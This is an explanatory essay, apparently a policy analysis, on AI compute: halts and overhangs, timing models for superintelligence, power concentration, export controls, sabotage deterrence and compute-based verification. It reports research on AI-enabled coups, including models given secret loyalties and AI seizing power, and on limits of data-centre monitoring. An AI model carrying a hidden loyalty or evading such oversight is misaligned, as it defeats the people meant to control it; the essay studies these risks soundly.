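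The backlog is much smaller if the halt also slows chip production or research. The last column below shows how far AI remains behind schedule after developers have used up the backlog, assuming growth then returns to 9.9-fold a year.

| What grows during the halt | Backlog after three years | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|
| Chips 3.3-fold and software 3-fold a year | 970 times | none |
| Chips and software 2-fold a year each | 64 times | 14 months |
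| Chips only, 3.3-fold a year | 36 times | 17 months |
| Software only, 3-fold a year | 27 times | 19 months |
| Neither | none | 3 years |

Without a halt, effective compute would also grow 970-fold in those three years, but at a steady pace. If developers needed one year after the halt to catch up completely, they would fit four years of growth into that year.

A system that needs ten times the initial effective compute would arrive after about one year without a halt and after three years and three months with one. A system that needs 970 times the initial effective compute would arrive after three years without a halt and after three years and nine months with one. The halt would therefore delay the more powerful system by only nine months and cut the time between the two systems from two years to six months.

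Even so, AI would be less capable at every date until it had caught up. Anyone who opposes the halt on these grounds has to believe that having a year and a half less between the two systems does more harm than the delay does good.

### Whether a halt would end in a jump

Governments seldom lift a ban completely. Heninger (2023) points out in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* that when a temporary ban is about to expire, the coalition behind it still exists, while the industry that opposes it has probably lost money and influence. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences introduced a temporary ban on recombinant DNA experiments, and strict guidelines replaced it a year later. Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium of 2011 led to a complete exit from nuclear power. If a halt on AI became permanent, nobody would use the backlog that had built up during it.

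An international halt could also end because one country broke it, and growing compute would make that more tempting. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models two countries, one six months behind the other, that pause while their computing capacity doubles every six months. If the country that is behind secretly resumed work on the first day of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the level at which the leader stopped. If it waited two years, it would have 16 times the compute and need only 5.74 months, so the leader would have less time to notice and respond.

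In Gan's example, both countries benefit from keeping the agreement only until month 18.9, because deterring a breach becomes harder as the response time shrinks. If they match each other's safety research and can verify it, this extends to month 25.5. The inputs are illustrative, but both periods are much shorter than the pause in *Plan A*, a proposal by the non-profit AI Futures Project, in which the United States and China stop AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume in 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the plan's aim as slowing superintelligence so that the world is ready for it.

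The second premise, that chips keep accumulating, depends on demand. AI is one of the main markets for graphics chips and the only market for some specialised designs, so a ban on large training runs would give chipmakers less reason to expand. But companies already lack the computing power to meet demand for existing models, so a ban that covered only training might barely slow chip production for the first few years.

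A halt can also cover hardware. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want a global ban on advanced AI that extends to its computing infrastructure and to research into better algorithms. There would be no backlog if the ban worked, but if it stopped only chip production and algorithm research continued, three years of better algorithms would still leave a 27-fold backlog.

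Developers would also need time to use a backlog. They would have to take chips away from paying customers, gather enough of them at connected sites, rehire specialists and prepare the training run. The run itself takes about three months. If they knew when the halt would end, they could do much of the preparation beforehand. It therefore seems unlikely that they would catch up within weeks, but they could plausibly do so within a year.

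Heninger examined several hundred graphs of technological progress to see whether other technologies had jumped ahead after a pause. The closest case was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry, and did not resume in earnest until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Once private buyers could get them, jet-powered cars broke the record repeatedly within two years, though the record never quite returned to its earlier trend.

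Readers of Heninger's article suggested warships as another example. Tonnage figures seem to show an overhang in the US navy between the world wars, and perhaps in Italy's, but not in any other great power's.

This search makes an overhang seem less likely, but few of the graphs seem to show a technology that outsiders halted while its most important input kept improving. A reader of AI Impacts objected that most technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, whereas AI may be limited by compute, which gets cheaper during a pause. Jet engines could improve without fast cars, which make up almost none of their market. But AI makes up a large share of the market for its chips, so pausing AI should slow their improvement and leave a smaller backlog.

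### Whether a jump is worse than steady progress

A sudden jump in AI capability would leave people less time to learn from weaker systems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used this argument in 2023 to justify moving quickly. If the best AI systems always needed most of the available hardware, no single breakthrough could suddenly make it possible to run thousands of them.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* that building AI early does not prevent a jump in capability. An AI that needed a large share of the world's compute might discover algorithms and chip designs that soon made it possible to run a thousand faster AIs. They add that Altman later rushed to build far more hardware, which undermined the original justification for building AI early.

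Training can also create an overhang without a pause, because the chips that trained a model can run it once training ends. If a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about as large as the largest on Epoch AI's list, takes three months, its chips perform roughly 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain-equivalent, the same chips could then run about 60,000 brain-equivalents.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that practice with stronger and stronger models would teach developers to control a superintelligence. Developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them part by part, and nobody knows how to grow one that reliably cares about what its designers intend. Researchers who expect to learn most from near-superhuman models have more reason to fear a jump. But if those models would have appeared only in the last year before superintelligence even without a jump, researchers would lose little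 time with them in a catch-up that also took about a year.

Another paper by Gan (2026), *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the danger of using an AI, which grows with each month of use, from the danger of making it more capable, which grows with each gain in capability. In Gan's scenario, AI takes 18 months to get from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at virtually everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe during that time. The 75% figure is a judgement taken from an example by the AI Futures Project, and most of the other inputs are also judgements.

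In the model, a one-year pause at the start of this period lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 70%, even if developers learn nothing about safety during it. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so afterwards developers spend less time at each of the later, more dangerous levels. If the pause begins after month 12.8, it raises the risk, because the AI already in use is dangerous by then.

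This seemingly reassuring result about overhangs follows from the assumption that a given gain in capability is equally dangerous whether it takes a month or a year, which opponents of a pause deny. Gan acknowledges that rapid catch-up could add risk if danger rose more than proportionally with speed.

### What a delay costs

A delay that makes AI safer also postpones whatever good superintelligence might do. Bostrom has written two papers on this trade-off, and their conclusions are nearly opposite because they are based on the interests of different people.

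"Astronomical Waste" (2003) argues that a utilitarian who gives equal weight to everyone who could ever live should accept a delay of more than ten million years to lower existential risk by one percentage point. If civilisation spread through nearby galaxies, it might support enormous numbers of people for billions of years. Each year of delay would lose many of those potential lives, but extinction would lose all of them. Ten million years is 1% of a billion-year future, so losing that much time is about as bad as a 1% chance of extinction. By the same reasoning, a three-year halt is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by one in 300 million.

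This conclusion assumes that future people count as much as present ones, that twice as many good lives are twice as valuable, and that waiting does not make the eventual civilisation worse. Many people reject at least one of these assumptions. Bostrom recognised in 2003 that someone who cares only about people already alive would have to balance the risk of extinction against the risk of dying of old age first.

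*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 62 million people die each year, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. Even if it could end all deaths at once, a three-year halt would save more existing lives than were lost during it if the halt lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 2.3 percentage points.

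Bostrom counts years of life instead of deaths. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it immediately then raises average life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth about 40 years. This is a break-even point under very favourable assumptions, and Bostrom goes on to ask whether waiting would be better still:

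best delay = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk of catastrophe today, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The annual death rate is m₀ (2.5%) before superintelligence and m₁ (0.07%) afterwards. The formula balances the lives that another year of safety work would save against the deaths during that year. If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19%. If it halves the risk every year, it is better to wait until the risk is about 3%.

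The table gives some of the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly reduction in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no delay | no delay | no delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | no delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

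The best delay can change greatly with the assumptions. If the risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best delay is zero. It becomes 29 years if people value each future year 3% less than the one before, and zero again if life after superintelligence is also twice as good. If people value extra years less the more of them they have, it becomes 4.4 years.

The death rate in the formula is also too high for short delays. Bostrom gets 2.5% a year by dividing one by the 40 years people have left, but 62 million people die each year, less than 0.8% of the world's population. Most people alive today will die decades from now, so fewer people would die during a short delay than the formula implies. For a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, using the actual death rate raises the best delay from 9.4 years to nearly 20. Allowing for the ageing of today's population makes it somewhat shorter.

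In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's calculation omits future generations, as well as what people now alive care about besides their own lifespan and quality of life. He thinks few of them would accept a substantial chance of everyone dying in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He also thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

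In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom answered that counting only existing people's interests is not the correct moral view but may be one component of it. That is a reasonable defence of the exercise, but it also means that the best delays in the table are probably too short for anyone who gives future people even modest weight.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the risk from AI with the other dangers to humanity as a whole. In the model, waiting makes sense as long as another year of safety work lowers the risk from AI by more than the risk other dangers pose that year. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few percent, and warned that people who cared mainly about their own survival would rationally accept even more.

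### Using the time

All these calculations depend on how fast safety research reduces the risk, and nobody has measured that. Gan expresses the value of a short pause as:

value of one month = safety knowledge gained × danger still ahead − danger from the AI already in use

At the start of Gan's 18-month scenario, the remaining danger is 1.386, which corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. A month of ordinary safety research lowers it by about 8.6%, or 0.119, while the AI already in use adds 0.002, for a net reduction of 0.117. If developers move their capability research compute to safety, they learn 2.16 times as fast and the net reduction is 0.255.

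A full year of this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15% if developers then return to their original pace. Compute quadruples during the year, so that pace takes an eighth of their compute instead of half, which frees the rest for other uses. An overhang can therefore help if developers use it for safety. If a similar pause starts six weeks later and developers then resume with half of their larger supply of compute, the remaining risk is 20%.

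Gan and Bostrom differ on when to pause. Bostrom advises building AGI quickly, then waiting months or a few years before deploying it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." Researchers could use that time to test the actual system and use it to speed up their own work. In Gan's basic scenario, the best time to pause is at the start, because what researchers learn then protects every later model. The best time moves to month 9.2 only if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of the earlier knowledge stops being useful. Even then, waiting lowers the risk by only three percentage points more than pausing at the start.

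Some proposals would stop capability research without directing the compute to safety. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives as its simplest option a temporary pause in which companies might have to use all their compute for inference. The Institute for Progress suggests moving compute and staff towards inference and new applications if automated AI research becomes too dangerous. Shifting compute to inference would give customers more of the benefits that Bostrom worries about postponing. But in Gan's model, a pause with all compute on inference builds safety knowledge at only half the usual speed, and developers could return the same chips to training when the pause ended.

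### Delays that nobody plans

A power shortage slows AI without anyone deciding to make it safer. Companies may be tempted to cut safety research because it brings in less immediate revenue than serving customers. AI also keeps advancing, but more slowly, so it spends longer at each level of capability, including the dangerous ones.

Gan's results for a different policy show how much the effect of a delay could depend on how the time is used. The policy cuts capability research from 50% of compute to 7.7%, reserves a quarter of compute for safety, and stretches the 18 months to 30. The extra year raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points if safety research achieves nothing, but the policy lowers it by 15 to 71 points across ten versions of the model if the research works. A power shortage could cause the same delay, but it would not reserve any compute for safety.

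Shortages can also produce overhangs. Tunguz's *What if we run out of capacity* quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warning in October 2025 that the company might have chips in inventory with nowhere to plug them in. If chips piled up for years, new power plants could bring a large backlog into use.

That backlog would probably reach developers more gradually than one left by a ban. Utilities connect data centres site by site, and the stored chips lose value as better ones appear. Developers can also use improved algorithms immediately on the machines that already have power, so fewer improvements accumulate. A power shortage is therefore less likely than a ban on training to end in a sudden jump, but any gain in safety depends on researchers making progress with the compute that companies leave them.

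## Whether scarcity concentrates power

When chips are scarce, the companies and countries that already have them can keep improving their AI while others wait. This could leave a few people with enormous power, but it could also keep superintelligence away from careless developers and terrorists.

### Who owns and uses AI compute

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone had about a quarter.

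The owners are often not the users. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies, while Google and Meta spend much of theirs on search and advertising. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much each leading developer was using in December 2025:

| Developer | Compute used (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3–2.2 million |
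| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0–2.5 million |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8–1.7 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6–1.6 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | 0.55–0.7 million |

Together they used about 6 million, or 30% of everything chipmakers had sold by then. No single developer was far ahead of the rest.

Countries differ much more in how much AI compute they have. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is widening, with the United States receiving 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch data reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

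Even fewer companies make the chips. MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026) puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market above 80%, though Google's own chips are becoming a serious alternative. Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Nvidia is expected to produce an average of nearly 6 million a quarter in 2026.

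Nvidia designs its chips but relies on the Taiwanese company TSMC to manufacture them. TSMC prints its finest circuits with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. Even Huawei's best chip of 2025 contained processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea.

The dependence is mutual. China has about 90% of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors, according to Ruberry (2026) in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*. A government that wanted to dominate the world with AI would therefore need other countries to keep supplying it, unless it already had enough chips.

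### How a compute lead could become a seizure of power

Frontier AI has large fixed costs. In an interview reposted in *News You Can Use* (2025), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, said the chips for a frontier system already cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so few developers can afford to build one. That cost has since risen a great deal.

The same chips then determine how many AI workers each developer can run. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, or roughly one brain-equivalent. With suitable software, OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 could have run about 1.7 million brain-equivalents, while a newcomer with 10,000 chips could have run about 10,000. The developer with more workers could use them to design better AI, which would widen its lead, or to help it take over a country.

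Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, examine the second possibility. Even dictators depend on soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. AI that outperformed top experts at weapons development, military strategy and hacking would reduce that dependence. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of the argument, names leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to attempt a coup, and warns that one could happen even in an established democracy.

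Davidson and colleagues identify three things that would make a coup easier. A leader could replace human staff with AI systems that obey only that leader. Someone who helps build a model could give it a secret loyalty that is hard to detect. A few people could also have exclusive access to AI with the abilities a coup requires.

Scarce compute contributes most directly to exclusive access, because fewer projects can afford to compete. It can also concentrate power inside a company. A company that cannot serve every customer has a reason to keep its best model for internal use, and its executives decide which employees may use it.

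The link to the other two dangers is weaker. A president who controls an army of obedient robots does not need a monopoly on compute. But a secret loyalty does more damage in a concentrated market, because the same corrupted model may be running in the army, the police and the civil service.

A country could also become dominant without a coup. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) discusses several mechanisms that would concentrate power. One depends on economic growth speeding up as the economy gets larger, which could happen if AI and robots did most of the work, including building more AI and robots.

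With ordinary exponential growth, a country that starts 10% ahead of its rival stays 10% ahead if both grow at the same rate. Suppose instead that each country's growth rate is proportional to the size of its economy, and that the smaller country initially grows at 10% a year. After nine years, the smaller economy is 10 times its original size and the larger one is 100 times its original size. The leader has gone from being 10% larger than its rival to being 11 times as large, without attacking anyone.

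Such growth needs enormous numbers of factories and power stations, so a shortage of energy or materials would hinder it. In a software intelligence explosion, by contrast, scarcity helps the owners of existing chips.

Most people who might attempt a coup also depend on others for their compute. OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing capacity from companies that could in principle cut them off, and every large data centre needs a power supply that a government can interrupt. These checks would be much weaker against a head of state, or a company that owned its chips and generated its own electricity.

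An attempted coup could also make it easier for AI to take over. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong, one participant pointed out that anyone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it with that power, and could hardly ask others to keep it under control. Concentration would then make both main dangers worse.

### Why fewer developers might be safer

Five companies can agree on safety rules more easily than five hundred, and inspectors can watch them more closely. Cheap superintelligence would also reach people who should not have it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that widely available AI hackers and virologists would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe.

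*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of how competition affects safety. In the model, n teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

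A team's payoff is 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins without one. The enmity e is 0 when a team does not care who wins, and 1 when it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how skilled it or anyone else is. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount x raises its chance of winning by x ÷ μ, and each extra win is worth e × s. But it would have won one race in n anyway, and in those races the cut makes its own AI more dangerous, at an average cost of x ÷ n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives:

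safety = μ ÷ (n × e), up to a maximum of 1

The table shows the resulting chance of disaster.

| Teams | Full enmity (e = 1, μ = 1) | Half enmity (e = 0.5, μ = 1) | Full enmity, skill matters more (e = 1, μ = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| 10 | 90% | 80% | 60% |

More competitors make the race more dangerous, especially when cutting corners on safety matters more than skill. These percentages support the view that a small number of developers would be safer, but they are not forecasts, since nobody can measure μ or e.

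Reducing the number of teams might not reduce the risk. The formula multiplies the number of teams by their enmity, so five teams with an enmity of 0.4 are as dangerous as two with an enmity of 1. If a chip shortage left only one American and one Chinese project, and each dreaded the other's victory, the risk could be as high as it was among five commercial rivals.

Knowledge about the race can also make it more dangerous. If two fully hostile teams each know their own skill, the chance of disaster in the first column rises from 50% to 67%. A team that knows it is weak can win only by taking more risks, and stronger teams have to respond. A small number of developers may be easier to inspect, but it would be a mistake to let rivals see the inspectors' findings.

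The model leaves out what the winner does with a safe AI. A company that used one to abolish elections would still get the full payoff of 1. With a single developer, there would be no race and no reason to skimp on safety, but a coup would also be easiest. The result therefore supports having fewer developers as protection against loss of control, but not against tyranny. Even the protection against loss of control assumes that a developer without rivals understands the danger, and some developers may be overconfident.

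### What copying does to a lead

Scarcity can keep the number of developers small only if latecomers cannot copy the leaders cheaply. The first developer to reach a capability spends much more than the second, mainly because it has to find out what works.

A follower that already knew which methods worked could skip the experiments, which took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. If it also waited a year for algorithms to become three times as efficient, its final training run would need only a third as much compute. In total, the follower would need about a thirtieth of the compute the first developer used. This is close to a best case for the follower, since leading companies keep many of their methods secret and it would still have to run some experiments.

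Copying costs even less when a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone can download them and run the model. As of late 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and only months behind the leading closed ones. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers have built products on Chinese open models.

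A developer can also copy some of a closed model's abilities through distillation, which means training a smaller model on a stronger model's answers. In *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), Reuters reports that distillation has spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use, based on a review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. In one example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used these to improve a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba.

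A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because a developer pays once for an answer from an expensive American model, then uses it in training as often as it likes. But distillation preserves only selected skills, and the developer still needs advanced chips. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

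Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The second account is more convincing, because Chinese developers publish capable models of their own that Americans find worth using.

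Even so, a lag of a few months would matter far more during an intelligence explosion. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a follower that is six months behind has about a third of the leader's. If it grows 100,000-fold in a year, a six-month lag leaves the follower with about one three-hundredth. The leader could also stop selling access to its best model, and then nobody outside the company could distil it.

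A copied model also needs chips to run on. A terrorist who wants help with a virus may need only one copy of a capable model, so easy copying removes most of the protection that scarcity offers against such misuse. Someone who wants to replace a civil service or outpace a rival's research needs millions of copies, which still require large data centres. Scarce compute may therefore be a poor defence against small groups while still giving large organisations an advantage over everyone else.

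### What export controls achieve

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but its policy has changed repeatedly. The government halted exports in April 2025 and allowed Nvidia to resume selling its weaker H20 chip three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, 2025). In December 2025 it announced it would allow sales of the H200, which McGuire describes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* as the most powerful AI chip the government had ever approved for China.

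The government tightened the rules again on 16 November 2026. After 90 days, exporters will need licences to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). The rule applies to data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing capacity to companies in countries under a US arms embargo (*US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China*, 2026). The commerce secretary has wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards (Wang, *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole*, 2026).

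Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how large this loophole is. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had also brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the AI compute in the country.

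Despite these leaks, the controls seem to limit what China can make. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, about a quarter as many as Nvidia. But each chip is so much weaker that their combined computing power would be less than 4% of Nvidia's. China cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, so its leading chipmaker, SMIC, fits only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC.

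The tighter limit for now is high-bandwidth memory, which supplies a chip with data fast enough to keep it busy. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made memory, its output might stay around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Epoch calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

Critics of the export controls argue that they help Chinese chipmakers by removing their strongest competitor. *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors* (Castellano, 2026) suggests that the restrictions may be giving Huawei and others a market opening that subsidies never could. The Institute for Progress notes that American policymakers might want to sell China better chips to deny Huawei a market.

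But Huawei has enough customers. Chinese regulators had already banned purchases of two of Nvidia's weaker chips, apparently to promote domestic ones. Memory limits how many chips Huawei can produce, so more demand would do little to increase its output over the next couple of years. Castellano's argument is stronger in the longer run, because the revenue could pay for new designs. Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits to make up for its less advanced manufacturing, and expects the first AI chip of this kind in 2030.

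The controls have also forced Chinese developers to use their chips more efficiently. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* describes several such adaptations, but it also reports that using Huawei's chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model. American developers are worse off when chips go to China. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that the shortage gives the United States more reason to ensure that every chip goes to its most valuable use.

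A general shortage of compute makes the leader's advantage last longer, even if its share of the world's compute stays the same. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. If both countries had equally good algorithms and effective compute grew tenfold a year, China would reach the present American level in about ten months. Controls that doubled the gap would add less than four months. If spending on chips stopped rising and effective compute grew only 4.5-fold a year, China would need about 16 months to reach the present American level, even with the gap at its current size.

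Whether a longer lead makes the world safer depends on how the leader uses it. In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, when all the teams know one another's skill, the leader's level of safety equals its lead over the second team divided by the teams' enmity. A team that is further ahead can take more precautions without being overtaken. But export controls that lengthen the lead may also make rivals more hostile, and if both the lead and the enmity double, safety stays the same.

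### Whether vulnerable data centres could deter a bid for dominance

A country that falls behind could also attack the leader's data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think this threat could deter any state from trying to dominate the world with superintelligence. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which no nuclear power attacks first because each expects devastating retaliation.

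The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* argues that states have a reason to sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, for example with cyberattacks. The rival could undermine their security if it keeps control of the superintelligence, and would endanger every state if it loses control. If the leading state expects sabotage, it may never make the attempt.

Concentrating compute in large data centres makes the threat of sabotage more credible, because these sites are hard to hide and take years to replace. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that just over 60 very large sites, finished or under construction, represent about 27% of the world's AI compute. Only three of them are in China. The United States would have far more to lose than China if each sabotaged the other's data centres, but it is also the country most likely to need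 deterring.

However, destroying those sites would leave nearly three-quarters of the world's compute intact. At recent growth rates, chipmakers would replace the lost chips in about three months, although rebuilding the sites would take much longer. Sabotage could delay a project that needs one very large training run, but a rival would have to keep attacking to stop a determined state permanently.

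*The jackpot jinx* argues that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is false, because the threat of sabotage doesn't lead to a stable equilibrium and increases the risk of miscalculation. A nuclear power that attacks first can expect to be destroyed, but a state racing for superintelligence may lose only some buildings and chips. If the gain from success were nine times the loss from failure, racing would be worthwhile unless sabotage had more than a 90% chance of working. Few governments could be that confident of stopping a rival, and those that were unsure might attack too early or too hard.

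Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to such critics that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. They therefore think that threats of sabotage are likely whether or not anyone recommends them, and that the right measures could make the situation more stable. This is a good reason for governments to prepare for such threats, but it does not show that the threats would work.

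Deterrence would be least reliable in a software intelligence explosion. Rivals would have to notice it without seeing any new construction, and they might have only months to decide whether to attack. If better algorithms then let the project continue on a few thousand chips in an ordinary building, rivals might not know what to attack.

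## Using compute to limit and verify AI development

Governments that fear each other's AI projects could agree on limits instead of threatening sabotage. Any limit, whether in a national law or a treaty, needs something inspectors can find and count. Of all the inputs to AI, chips are the easiest to find and count.

### Why chips are easier to govern than ideas

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, compare compute with the data, algorithms and talent that AI development also needs. Compute is the only one of the four that they rate high for how easily its owners can keep others from using it. It also comes out ahead on three other properties:

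| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can detect it | High | Low | Low | Medium |
| Regulators can measure it | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Few suppliers control it | High | Low | Medium | Medium |

Large AI data centres are easy to detect because they can cover several football fields and need permits, cooling equipment and a lot of electricity. The owner of a chip can stop other people from using it, and a chip in use for one job cannot do another at the same time. But anyone can copy an algorithm once it is published. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

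Chips also have known speeds, so a regulator can add up a company's computing capacity, but it has no comparable way to measure the talent of the company's employees. Few companies can make advanced chips, so inspectors could track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

Governments could use these properties to learn who is developing advanced AI, to influence who gets the means to do so, and to enforce rules. For example, cloud companies might have to report customers who run very large training jobs. A more speculative idea is to build chips that start a large job only after several parties approve it, much like nuclear weapon locks that need more than one authorised person.

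Most proposals restrict training because a finished model is much harder to contain. Running one copy takes relatively little compute, and thieves could spread copies widely even if the developer never released the model.

### What a data centre's power draw reveals

Power draw puts a rough upper limit on a site's computing capacity. Sastry and colleagues calculate that 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting storage, networking and cooling. At half their peak speed, those chips would perform about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in three months. If inspectors knew that a 25-megawatt site held only H100s, they could conclude that it had not completed a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in that time. They would need to know the type of chip because more efficient chips do more computation with the same power.

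Inspectors can learn much less from power draw about what the chips are doing. The site might be training a new model, running an old one for customers or doing work that has nothing to do with AI. Scher and colleagues think power, heat and network traffic would give some clues from outside the building, but reasonable assurance would probably require inspectors, cameras or monitoring devices inside.

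Smaller sites are also harder to find. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide and that intelligence agencies can probably locate one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

### Compute thresholds in law

Laws in the European Union, California and New York use training compute to decide which developers have extra duties. The EU and California laws already apply, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

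| Law | Training compute | Duties above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days; with annual revenue above $500 million, also publish a safety framework |
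| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | With annual revenue above $500 million, publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |

None of these laws bans a model for exceeding the threshold. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that frontier developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. The compute threshold identifies the few developers who must do this. The largest training run on Epoch AI's list used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is five times the American thresholds and 50 times the European one.

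Lawmakers chose compute because developers can estimate it before training begins, and because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. But compute is only a proxy for risk, since two models trained with the same amount can differ in what they learned, how well their safeguards work and who has access to them. The EU law allows for this by letting a developer argue that a model above the threshold does not pose a systemic risk, and by letting the Commission decide that a model below it does.

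The thresholds may soon change. A California bill from December 2026, AB 1, would lower the state's threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, that would, for three years, override state laws specifically regulating the development of AI models.

### Proposals to limit the pace of development

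Some newer proposals would slow AI development itself. In mid-2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for "pacing" automated AI development.

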